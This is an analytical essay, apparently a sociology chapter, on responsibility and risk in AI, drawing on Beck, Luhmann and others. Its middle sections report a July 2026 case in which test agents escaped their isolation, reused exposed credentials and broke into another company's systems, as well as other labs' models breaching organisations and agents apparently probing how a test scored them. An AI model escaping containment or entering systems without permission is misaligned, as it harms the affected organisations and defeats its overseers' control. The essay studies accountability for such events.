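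Perhaps nobody has a complete map of how an AI system's parts connect. White and Lidskog's *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2021) reviews research on AI to identify what developers and regulators do not know, and how much of it they could learn. Large software projects combine many small pieces of code from different libraries and rely on hardware, data and communication protocols that the programmers have to trust. A neural network adds another difficulty because it can't give its makers a description of the patterns it learns.

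One of their examples comes from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose student trained a model to distinguish photographs with animals from those without. The model had learned to detect the blurred backgrounds that photographers often use to make an animal stand out. Such a model might do well on test photographs similar to its training data but fail in use, for example on a picture of a dog in front of a sharply focused hedge.

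White and Lidskog expect research to remove only some of this ignorance. Developers lack the time and the methods to learn everything about a system's behaviour before they release it. New findings also tend to reveal new gaps in knowledge, and people can recognize some surprises only afterwards because nobody thought to look for them. White and Lidskog therefore want regulators to pay attention to where organizations use AI, and to limit the damage a system could do there if it failed in an unforeseen way.

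White and Lidskog cite neither Beck nor Giddens, though what they describe closely resembles Giddens's manufactured risk. Their account improves on the ordinary word "uncertainty" because it separates ignorance that more testing would remove from ignorance that would remain. A regulator who considers only the first kind may approve a system once it passes enough tests. White and Lidskog say less about how much unavoidable ignorance is too much, or who should decide, though they mention predictive policing as something society might do better not to build.

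### Kusche on whether AI is a risk of the same kind

Kusche (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and/as Risk*, asks what happens when people think about AI in terms of risk. She uses Luhmann's distinction between the risks people take and the dangers they face from outside.

Kusche starts by observing that people worry about the risks of AI, as they do about those of a pesticide or a reactor, but also use AI to predict other risks. In August 2020 she searched Google Scholar for "risk prediction" together with "machine learning" and got about 19,800 results, on subjects such as disease, floods, bankruptcy and crime. Beck thought insurance would fail where nobody could calculate the odds, but AI could in principle also undermine it by making the odds too clear.

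For example, suppose 100 drivers each face what looks like the same risk, and one of them will have an accident costing €10,000. Leaving aside the insurer's costs, each driver can pay a premium of €100. If the insurer could predict exactly which driver would crash, that driver's premium would be €10,000, the other 99 would have no reason to buy insurance, and no risk would be left to share. Kusche reports that car insurers have used the new data to refine their existing classes of drivers, but have not gone nearly this far.

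She finds that people's fears about AI differ from those about Bhopal or Chernobyl. Engineers worry about malfunctions, but the wider debate centres on what AI may do to society even when it works reliably. The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, for instance, listed "immaterial" harms such as lost privacy and discrimination in access to jobs, which are very close to Beck's side effects.

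Governments, companies and researchers responded with a large number of ethical guidelines. Kusche thinks these only superficially address sociologists' long-standing complaint that official risk assessments left out values. Her main example is a proposal from a group led by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and the engineering association VDE. The group wanted to give AI systems an ethics label by translating values such as fairness into criteria, then into indicators, and then into things an assessor can observe. It also wanted to sort uses of AI by how much harm a system could do and how much people would depend on it.

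The group admitted that nobody can deduce the criteria from the values, so somebody has to argue for them. Kusche objects that a label then makes the result look like a property of the software. A committee might decide, for example, that a hiring program is fair if it rejects equal shares of men and women. Others might reasonably prefer a different test. But an employer who sees only a high fairness score won't know that the committee chose one test over others, and neither will the applicants.

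Luhmann's distinction helps explain why decision-makers find such methods attractive. After the long protests against nuclear power in Germany, politicians and companies know that the public may blame them for a technology. The European Commission promotes AI for economic competitiveness, so it is an obvious target for blame if things go wrong. Deferring to experts lowers that political risk. Experts can turn a vague worry into what Kusche calls **specified non-knowledge**, a gap in knowledge defined so narrowly that research might fill it.

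Calculating risk from past records works fairly well for burglary. Police have records of break-ins, so an analyst can estimate where the next ones are likely and a commander can send officers there. The risks of AI itself are harder to specify, because they may come from whatever the designers left out when they chose the data, the model and the tests. There are no records from which to calculate those risks, but Kusche argues that calling them "risks" still gives experts' guesses some of the authority of statistics.

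Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops could resist this by finding experts who disagreed with the official ones and treating the disagreement as proof that nobody could specify the dangers. They could then reject the possible harm outright, without bargaining over its probability. Kusche concludes that this kind of politicization, in which those affected turn against those who decide, "is not in sight in the case of AI". She allows that this may change, but sees reason to think it won't as long as people keep discussing AI in terms of risk.

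Kusche gives two mutually reinforcing reasons. First, when a welfare office automates benefit decisions, a dispute about who deserves help becomes one about whether to use a particular system and how risky it is. Second, ethical principles that might have justified a flat refusal become considerations for experts to weigh against others. She calls this good news for people who want AI to spread and rather bad news for those who fear that some of its effects on society will be irreversible.

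On her account, AI fits the theory only in part. It has decision-makers, people affected by their decisions and dangers that nobody can calculate, but it lacks the open conflict that this division has produced before. Her explanation covers more than industry lobbying, because well-meaning ethicists and regulators can take the politics out of a decision as effectively as lobbyists can. Her forecast is less secure. By her own account, official estimates of risk did not prevent the protests against nuclear power, and it is unclear why the same language should hold back protests over AI, since campaigners can call something a risk and still demand a ban.

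### Software as a reason not to answer

In Kusche's welfare example, an official who once decided individual cases now says that the system decided. Latsis and a co-author (2020), who had studied health policy, argued in The Conversation that AI "deresponsibilizes" people. They thought that public bodies and companies might adopt algorithms to protect themselves from blame. Bureaucracies have long let subordinates shift responsibility to rules and leaders, and with AI the leaders can also shift it to the system that recommended the policy.

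Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford (2020), in *Enchanted Determinism: Power without Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence*, trace part of the problem to how people talk about AI. When experts describe a system as both extraordinarily accurate and impossible to explain, they give others a reason to obey it and its makers a reason not to answer for it. Campolo and Crawford start from Weber's account of modern science as the disenchantment of the world and, like Latsis, don't need Beck for the argument. The familiar wish of organizations to avoid blame explains why a manager might welcome an opaque system even if nobody could show that it makes better decisions.

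In *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, a discussion paper from ESCP Business School, Heilbrunn (2026) distinguishes auditability, the ability to reconstruct how an organization reached a decision, from accountability, which requires somebody who can justify the decision and answer for its consequences. Suppose an AI-assisted recruitment system rejects an applicant. The company may have recorded the data, the model version and when each employee approved the result. The data scientist, the recruiter and the compliance officer can each explain their own step, but none can account for the whole decision.

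Heilbrunn concludes that auditability is replacing accountability. He draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who thought people could produce more than they could understand, and on Hannah Arendt's account of officials who follow procedures without exercising judgement. He therefore recommends that managers remain able, and expected, to question the software's suggestions, rather than just sign off on what it has in effect decided.

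The distinction resembles the one Galantino draws between attributability and accountability. It is useful because it implies that better record-keeping might not help a rejected applicant.

However, Heilbrunn's paper has not been peer reviewed, and its examples are illustrations rather than case studies. They don't show that accountability has declined, since large companies sent complainants from one department to another long before they had AI. A researcher could test the claim by comparing how often rejected applicants reached someone with the authority to reverse the decision, before and after employers introduced such software. Heilbrunn also makes accountability depend heavily on understanding the decision, though an executive can answer for choosing a system without being able to explain each of its outputs. Kusche's analysis suggests looking for the executive who decided to use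 the system, because automation replaces many small decisions about cases with that one large decision.

### Why so little on catastrophe?

Nearly all of this work concerns software that organizations already use. White and Lidskog mention superintelligence but set it aside for "more familiar" AI. Heilbrunn writes about recruitment, credit and staff appraisal. The catastrophe Beck described was complete surveillance, which people would survive. This emphasis is surprising for a tradition that became famous because of Chernobyl. It is partly justified because researchers can interview a rejected applicant or inspect a credit model, but can study a future catastrophe only through scenarios.

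An essay by the sociologist Sik, which the Hungarian news site 444 published in September 2026, is an exception. He starts from warnings by AI industry leaders that an irreversible catastrophe could begin within months. He lists ways this might happen, including mass unemployment, concentrated power, a collapse of shared knowledge and AI agents that escape human control. He thinks none of these is mainly a technical problem, because AI intensifies crises that modern societies already had. He says we need to explain why a civilization can't act together against a threat it is creating.

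Part of Sik's answer is competition. Stopping development would burst a stock-market bubble, and each great power fears handing dominance to its rival, so nobody slows down alone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had made much the same point in 2019, and economists would call it a collective action problem. Sik adds a deeper cause, taken from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Modern societies have lost faith in any shared goal other than accumulation and technical progress, so they have no goal that would justify limiting either. Sik would settle for holding AI at its present level for a while rather than ending it. He looks to civil society and civil disobedience to achieve this, though he fears there may not be enough time.

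Sik's appeal to values explains less than competition does. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol without first agreeing on the purpose of modern life. The danger was specific, the group of chemicals to control was limited, and the rules also applied to competitors. Sik is also too quick to call the loss of control over AI agents a mainly social problem. Competition may explain why a company releases an agent too early, but whether the agent then escapes also depends on how well engineers built and contained it.

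## Is there really no one to blame?

When an AI system does harm, Beck would expect nobody to answer for it, Giddens would expect blame to fall on whoever is easiest to reach, and Douglas would expect people to pick a culprit who suits them. We can roughly test these predictions against the flash crash of May 2010, an attack by OpenAI's software agents on another company in July 2026, and some similar breaches that year. In each case, different people may bear causal, moral and legal responsibility, which are much like Giddens's authorship, conduct and liability.

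### Why a culprit can be hard to find

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the **problem of many hands** in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson still thought officials should answer for what they personally knew and did, and he rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone equally. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software, which usually has many authors.

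The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We usually blame a machine's operator only if they could predict and control what it did. A machine that learns can keep changing after its makers finish it, often in ways they can't follow. Matthias argued that no one then has enough control to deserve the blame. This **responsibility gap** could arise even if only one person had worked on the machine.

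The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned with people who are blamed too much. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She called such a person a **moral crumple zone**. After the fatal Uber crash of 2018, for example, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, despite the disabled brake, but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators had found that she was looking at her phone, so she was partly at fault, but she had not designed the system, which relied on one bored person's attention.

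### The trader and the crash

The flash crash of 6 May 2010, which Critch and Russell gave as an example of diffused responsibility, was mostly over within about half an hour. Staff of the federal securities and futures regulators published their explanation that September. A mutual fund company wanted to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the stock market. Its program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

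The fund's program sold 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts, it would sell 900. If high-speed programs then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 50,000, the fund's program would sell 4,500, though no new buyer had appeared. Each program worked as its owner had designed it to, and the regulators described no crime. In 2010 this looked like a good example of Beck's organized irresponsibility.

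In April 2015, however, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. To mislead other traders, he had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them, an offence known as spoofing. The authorities said his orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time already served and a year of home confinement.

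The plea settled Sarao's legal responsibility for spoofing but not what had caused the crash. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin studied the trading data and thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash or that he could have foreseen it. They pointed to market conditions and the way one large sale was carried out. If they are right, the fund that made the sale contributed far more than Sarao but broke no law. Sarao deserved blame for deceiving other traders, but hardly for a trillion dollars of losses. Douglas's expectation therefore fits the later history better than Beck's, except that the man the prosecutors picked was guilty of spoofing.

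### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Agents are programs that can carry out a long series of actions without a person directing each one. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

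OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents got out through an internal service that supplied them with software, found login credentials that people had left exposed online, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack.

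The table, based mainly on these two accounts, lists who did what.

| Role | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Built the models | OpenAI | Trained the main model to be highly persistent, and unintentionally rewarded some probing outside the set task |
| Built the test | ExploitGym's developers | Included some impossible tasks by mistake |
| Supplied software | JFrog | Made the service the agents escaped through, which had flaws nobody had yet discovered |
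| Configured the test | OpenAI | Turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities |
| Supervised it | OpenAI's on-call staff and security leaders | Investigated alerts on 27 June and 5 July, before the attack |
| Disclosed the attack | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing the source; OpenAI did so on 21 July |
| Investigated | Both companies, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood | Reconstructed the agents' actions |
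| Paid | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Each had to repair its own systems; by mid-November no court had ruled on what OpenAI owed anyone |

With so many parties involved, each can easily pass the blame to another. The agents used a computer hosted by Modal, a cloud company. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that a customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet, and that Modal's own platform was sound (reproduced in Willison, 2026). OpenAI could likewise point to the benchmark. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. All these things may have contributed to the attack. But only OpenAI decided to run the test and could have stopped it at any time, so the problem of many hands is smaller here than the length of the table suggests.

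OpenAI also had warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet when it should not have. After the alert on 27 June, on-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of the software service. They took it offline and fixed what they had found, but leaders did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. When Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

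This weakens the case for a responsibility gap. OpenAI could still be responsible even though, as Matthias would rightly say, nobody there could have predicted the exact route the agents took. Similarly, an owner whose dog has got through the fence twice can be responsible for the next bite without knowing which neighbour it will bite. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, find the same pattern in disasters such as the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, where people knew of the hazard beforehand but organizational pressures kept them from acting on it.

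Moral responsibility is harder to assign to particular people. The on-call staff who let the June run continue would be the obvious moral crumple zone, since they were nearest to the controls. However, Kroll and colleagues' general advice to investigators is to assume that operators did their best with the information they had. OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including who may pause an activity. If the rules were unclear in June, the people who should have written them deserve more of the blame than the staff on duty that night. This fits Beck's account well, because several competent people each handled part of the problem and none had clear responsibility for the whole.

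The outside investigation could not settle that question. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, excluded the earlier incidents in training and its own response, and could remove any non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models worth about $400,000. They say they worried that a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings. They still disagree with OpenAI on one point. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. The public therefore has good independent evidence about what the agents did, but depends mostly on OpenAI for what its staff knew and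 decided.

### Who broke the law?

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. Once it knew, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. This matters because California's computer crime law is aimed at people who knowingly enter a system without permission.

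Wijk and colleagues found agents that had described the attack in their recorded reasoning as outside their assigned tasks. But Buddeberg (2026) notes in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that most philosophers think an AI system cannot be responsible for anything, because it lacks freedom and the ability to act for reasons. OpenAI's employees can be responsible, but by the company's account they did not know that the attack was happening. This split comes closer to a real responsibility gap than anything in the engineering, because courts look for one person who both knew and can be held responsible.

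Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 29 September. Its central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit seeks an order to stop further hacking. OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Hugging Face has not joined the suit. LASST bases its right to sue on a rather indirect injury, the staff time and resources it spent dealing with the incident (Business Today, *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*).

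California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided much of this difficulty when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. He argues that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, one that endangers a considerable number of people. Both claims concern the company's own behavior, so he does not have to prove that any person intended the attack. He also rejects the story of a rogue AI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety.

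The state says OpenAI told its investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, though it had made only 27 incidents public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations. The state also alleges that an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, and that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but the run continued for another two hours. In its August report, the company had said that its teams should pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. If the allegation is true, OpenAI will find it much harder to claim ignorance about September than about July.

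California wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000 across the two entities, about the value of the free credits OpenAI gave its outside investigators. A court might count violations differently and arrive at a far larger sum.

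### A contractor's mistake and an apology

Other developers have had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta also found its systems had hacked into places they should not have. In one set of that year's test breaches, developers pointed to a contractor's misconfiguration.

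The contractor's mistake may well have been the immediate cause. But a developer that hires someone to isolate a model it knows is good at hacking understands the danger better than the contractor does and can check the isolation before starting the test, so it keeps much of the moral responsibility. A contract may settle which of the two pays, though the organizations whose computers the models entered never signed it. Blaming the contractor can turn a whole firm into a moral crumple zone, especially one the public has never heard of.

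OpenAI apologized to a parliamentary inquiry for its models' access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Californian officials say the models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. Buddeberg distinguishes liability for an action from the duty to justify it to the people it affects. An apology to a parliament partly fulfils that duty, and Beck's theory gives little reason to expect one. But the apology does not settle what OpenAI owes anyone whose information its models accessed, or show who at the company could have prevented the access.

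### Who chose OpenAI?

By November many other American officials were pursuing AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others, the Associated Press reported in *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). According to a CBS report relayed by Bot Mutiny in *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), the agency opened the investigation in the summer and also planned to request information from METR. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the Hugging Face breach.

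Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures that a third party has approved, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). Arizona has begun a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over signs that agents entered banks' networks, according to the Vietnamese site Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026). At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

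This resembles Giddens's litigious society, but blame has spread less widely than he would expect. So far the accusers have mostly agreed on who should be held responsible. LASST, California and Florida did not go after JFrog, Modal or the makers of the benchmark. California's complaint includes 100 unnamed defendants, but that is a routine way to leave room for adding people later.

OpenAI's own reply, that California appears to "single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has found, fits Douglas's account better. The complaint has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have admitted to similar breaches and California has not brought the same case against them. But it supports suing more companies and does little to show that OpenAI is blameless. Douglas would also expect people with opposed political outlooks to choose different culprits. Yet Bonta, a Democrat, and Uthmeier and Hawley,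 both Republicans, have all gone after OpenAI, and the simplest explanation is that OpenAI ran the agents and has admitted it.

Hugging Face, the victim, has been more forgiving than the politicians. Luhmann would expect those who suffer from a decision to blame whoever made it, but Hugging Face stressed the absence of malice. One of its staff said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). That remark concerns the agent's apparent aim, and it cannot excuse the people who let the test continue.

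Beck's prediction therefore fails for causal responsibility, which OpenAI accepts, and, on the present evidence, for the moral responsibility of the company as a whole. It may still hold for individual employees, and it could yet hold in law, because a damaging report and many lawsuits do not establish legal liability.

### Harm without an incident report

These cases are comparatively easy because the companies behind the agents are known, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and investigators recovered some 17,600 separate actions. A gradual loss of human influence over the economy would have no specific date or log of actions. Officials also find it easier to organize a response to a danger with a villain. For example, Senator Maggie Hassan plans AI safety hearings in the new Congress in response to a government test in which four chatbots helped to plan terrorist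 attacks, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026).

Buddeberg draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young to explain why ordinary liability works badly for slow harm. Young studied exploitation in companies, where people could say that they had not known enough, that they worked for someone else, or that competition left them powerless. She wanted to keep individual liability but add a duty to change the arrangements, shared by everyone who helps to maintain an injustice or benefits from it. When so many people share a duty, each person's part can become so small that nobody acts on it. Buddeberg responds, following the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, that each person's share depends on their power to act, so the head of an AI company would carry far more than a customer.

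For the 2026 breaches, the most useful evidence would be internal messages and testimony showing who knew of the May and June warnings and who had the authority to stop the tests. The California case may force OpenAI to produce some of this evidence. METR wants independent investigators to determine whether particular training runs taught the agents to misbehave and whether the planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. In the contractor cases, the developers could publish the instructions they gave and any checks they made before the tests began.

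Slow harm requires a different kind of evidence. Researchers could compare companies under similar competitive pressure and see whether those that held back a risky product lost as much business as their rivals predicted. If they lost less, an executive who claims to have had no choice would be hard to believe.

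## Do the producers of a risk escape it?

People who produce a risk may avoid the courts and still be harmed by it. Beck thought that modern risks "sooner or later" also strike those who produce or profit from them, which he called the boomerang effect. The first chapter of *Risk Society* describes this effect and contains his best-known slogan, "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". The slogan means that a rich family can avoid hunger but breathes the same air as everyone else in the city.

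If Beck was right, the boomerang effect partly makes up for organized irresponsibility. A chemical company's director would have a reason to be careful even if no court could convict him.

### How a risk comes back

Beck says that modern risks can return to their producers as threats to property, profit and legitimacy, as well as illness. German farmers used 143 kilograms of artificial fertilizer per hectare in 1951 and 378 in 1983. Grain yields doubled over the period, but potato yields rose by only 20 percent. The soil also became less fertile and useful plants and animals disappeared, so the farmers were damaging the land they depended on.

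Property can also lose its value while the owner keeps the legal title, which Beck calls ecological expropriation. Land prices fall where a company plans a nuclear or coal-fired power station. A dying forest is worth less to its owner, and fishermen lose their living if news of poison in fish frightens customers. During a smog alert, even the polluting factories have to stop. A company the public blames may lose sales and have to spend heavily on advertising to win back trust.

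In most of these examples, however, one business harms another. The power company makes the neighbour's forest less valuable, and the chemical company ruins the fisherman. Beck acknowledges this when he says that the effect harms everyone, not only the individual source. This makes it a weak deterrent, because a factory owner who leaves out a filter saves its whole cost but breathes only a small part of the smoke.

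The words "sooner or later" also make the claim hard to refute. If a polluter dies rich and healthy at ninety, Beck's supporters can say that the boomerang effect is still to come.

### Buying distance from the danger

Beck knew that the poor were more exposed. In the same chapter he writes that "wealth accumulates at the top, risks at the bottom", and that people with enough income, power or education can buy safety. Low-income families live in the cheaper housing near factories, and companies move their most dangerous plants to poor countries. He quotes *Der Spiegel*'s reports on Villa Parisi, a Brazilian slum of 15,000 people surrounded by chemical works, where the supermarkets sold gas masks. He also quotes the magazine's report on the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed 3,000 people in the first week.

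He answered that these private escape routes narrow as risks multiply. Rich and poor households drink from the same water supply, and pesticides that a rich country exports come back to it in fruit, cacao beans and tea. This is true, but a trace of pesticide in a cup of tea is much less dangerous than a leaking factory next door, so the boomerang effect on the rich country may be very weak.

Mythen's complaint about Beck's reliance on worst-case accidents applies here too. A nuclear war might kill rich and poor alike, but most hazards are smaller, and some people can avoid them more easily than others. Scambler (2018), in *Sociological Theorists*, makes a similar objection about global warming, which he expects to harm Bangladesh disproportionately.

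Dean Curran developed these objections into a theory. Beck had argued that the spread of risk would make class less relevant. Curran (2013), in *Risk society and the distribution of bads*, agreed with Beck's critics that class still mattered but thought Beck's own ideas could help explain why. If societies distribute risks as well as wealth, a person's position depends on both, a combination Curran calls "risk-class". Beck replied the same year that "class" was too soft a category for the explosive inequalities of the new century, so he did not think risk had made people equal.

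In *Risk Mismatches and Inequalities*, Curran (2021) compares a group's share of the benefits from a risky activity with its share of the damage, and calls the difference a **risk mismatch**. A group that receives 20% of the benefits and 2% of the damage has an advantageous mismatch, even though it doesn't escape the damage entirely.

Curran builds on earlier research into the financial crisis of 2008. Before the crisis, senior staff at banks and other financial companies earned large bonuses on transactions that seemed to create value but mostly created risk. He calls this "risk illusion", a term he takes from Andrew Haldane and colleagues. The staff benefited whether or not the investments later failed, because by then other people owned them.

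Suppose a trading desk reports a profit of $100 million in each of four years and pays its staff a tenth of that in bonuses. In the fifth year the same investments lose $600 million. Over the five years the desk has lost $200 million before bonuses, but the staff have received $40 million, which they keep unless their contracts require repayment.

The crisis did harm the banks that had produced the risk. Some failed, and the public lost trust in the rest. But a bank's directors, traders and shareholders are different people, and Curran points out that when a court or regulator demands compensation, the current shareholders pay it. They may have bought their shares long after the traders left with their bonuses. Anyone who says that "the producer" suffered therefore has to explain which of these people did.

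In the 2021 article, Curran finds the same pattern in his main case, the oil and gas industry of the United States and Canada. Average pay in American oil and gas extraction was $164,811 in 2016, second only to the part of finance that deals in securities. He also cites an estimate that the consumption of the richest 1% of Americans caused 318 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions per person a year, about 51 times the world average. These people can move away from a flood plain or pay more for food after a bad harvest.

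Escaping a risk depends on having more money than other people, because there are only so many safe places. If a town has ten houses above the flood line, its ten richest families will probably live in them. Doubling everyone's income would raise the price of those houses and leave the same families in them. Curran gives a real example from Calgary, where the Bow River flooded some of the city's most expensive homes along with cheaper ones. Rents rose steeply afterwards, and the wealthier victims could pay them.

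Curran's evidence is much better on who gains than on who loses. He has figures for pay and emissions, but he concedes that nobody has a common measure for hunger, displacement and flood damage, and much of the harm from climate change is still to come. Vincent (2017), in *Book review*, adds that Curran's 2016 book could have said more about race and gender. Still, the financial crisis shows that a risk can harm the industry that produced it and miss many of the people who profited from it.

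### Skimmers, surfers and refuges

"Value skimmers" and "value surfers" both gain from a risk, but only the surfers share the loss. A banker who took his bonus in cash before 2008 and left was a skimmer, while a colleague on the same salary who kept all her savings in the bank's shares was a surfer. They may have sold the same mortgages, so the distinction depends on how people arrange their affairs, not on how careful they were at work.

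The question of whether producers escape a risk applies to the technology executives who have been preparing refuges. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) describes several of them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has been building a roughly 5,000-square-foot underground space in Hawaii, which he calls a "little shelter" and says is not a doomsday bunker. The investor Peter Thiel has a New Zealand passport and a large property there. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in California that he could fly to. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly told colleagues that they would build a bunker before releasing AI with general human-level abilities.

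Some people in the industry also hope to get rich before AI changes the economy. Il Post's *La Silicon Valley vuole accumulare soldi finché si può* (2026) quotes a young employee of an AI start-up who calls this the last chance to build a family fortune and avoid joining a permanent underclass. He will be a skimmer if he makes the fortune and AI then takes most people's jobs, but a surfer if he keeps all of it in shares of an AI company that collapses.

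A person can build a refuge from a risk without profiting from it. Huxiu (2026) republished an older Business Insider feature by Rob Price about an AI safety researcher who goes by the name Henry. Henry put the chance that AI would soon threaten everyone's survival at about 50%. He was hardly profiting from the danger, and he gave a third of his income to AI safety groups. He was also building a shelter against an engineered disease, using a tent, air filters and three years' worth of food. A company called Fonix was offering ready-made shelters for $39,000, but Henry expected his to cost less than $10,000, which many people who are not billionaires could afford.

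Refuges matter more for the boomerang effect if they make executives less careful, but Harrison Dupré's examples don't show that they do. The supplies Altman had in 2016 would have been useful in many kinds of disaster, and wealthy people bought remote land long before they worried about AI. An executive might also prepare a refuge because he is unusually worried, and so may be more careful than his colleagues.

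### When nobody would escape

Human extinction would spare nobody, including those who profit from producing the risk. It would be the most democratic of all risks in Beck's sense, and his argument might seem to imply that nobody would knowingly run it.

Beck noticed a problem with this when he wrote about nuclear war. A nuclear war would destroy the aggressor too, but the threat leaves no tangible traces before the war happens, and afterwards "nothing exists any more". A farmer can change his methods when his soil starts to fail. A company that caused human extinction would have no chance to change afterwards, so fear of the disaster would have to deter it in advance.

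That fear may be too weak even in a company that thinks clearly about its own interests. Consider a firm that can gain 100 by building a powerful AI system, in whatever units it likes, and that values its own ruin at a loss of 1,000. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the probability of ruin is p, the firm gains 100 with probability 1 − p and loses 1,000 with probability p. It comes out ahead on average as long as

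100 × (1 − p) > 1,000 × p,

which means that p has to be below 100/1,100, or about 9%.

If the same disaster would cause a loss of 1,000,000 to everyone together, and the firm counted that whole loss, it would go ahead only if p were below 100/1,000,100, or about 0.01%. The owners would accept a risk of 1%, about a hundred times that limit, because they count only their own deaths, even though they die with everyone else in both calculations.

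A defender of the firm could object that the calculation leaves out the public's gains. If the system would also cure diseases and raise incomes, so that everyone together gained 100,000, the acceptable risk for society would be 100,000/1,100,000, which is again about 9%. The arithmetic is correct, but the objection then depends on how large the public benefits are and who would receive them. It also depends on whether it is fair to add up gains and losses when the people who would die did not agree to the risk.

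The sum also treats the firm as a single person. An executive who expects ten rich years before any catastrophe may care more about those years than about the later loss. Il Post quotes Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that great companies would emerge in the meantime. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton doubts that companies think that far ahead, and thinks they are concentrating on short-term profits (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*).

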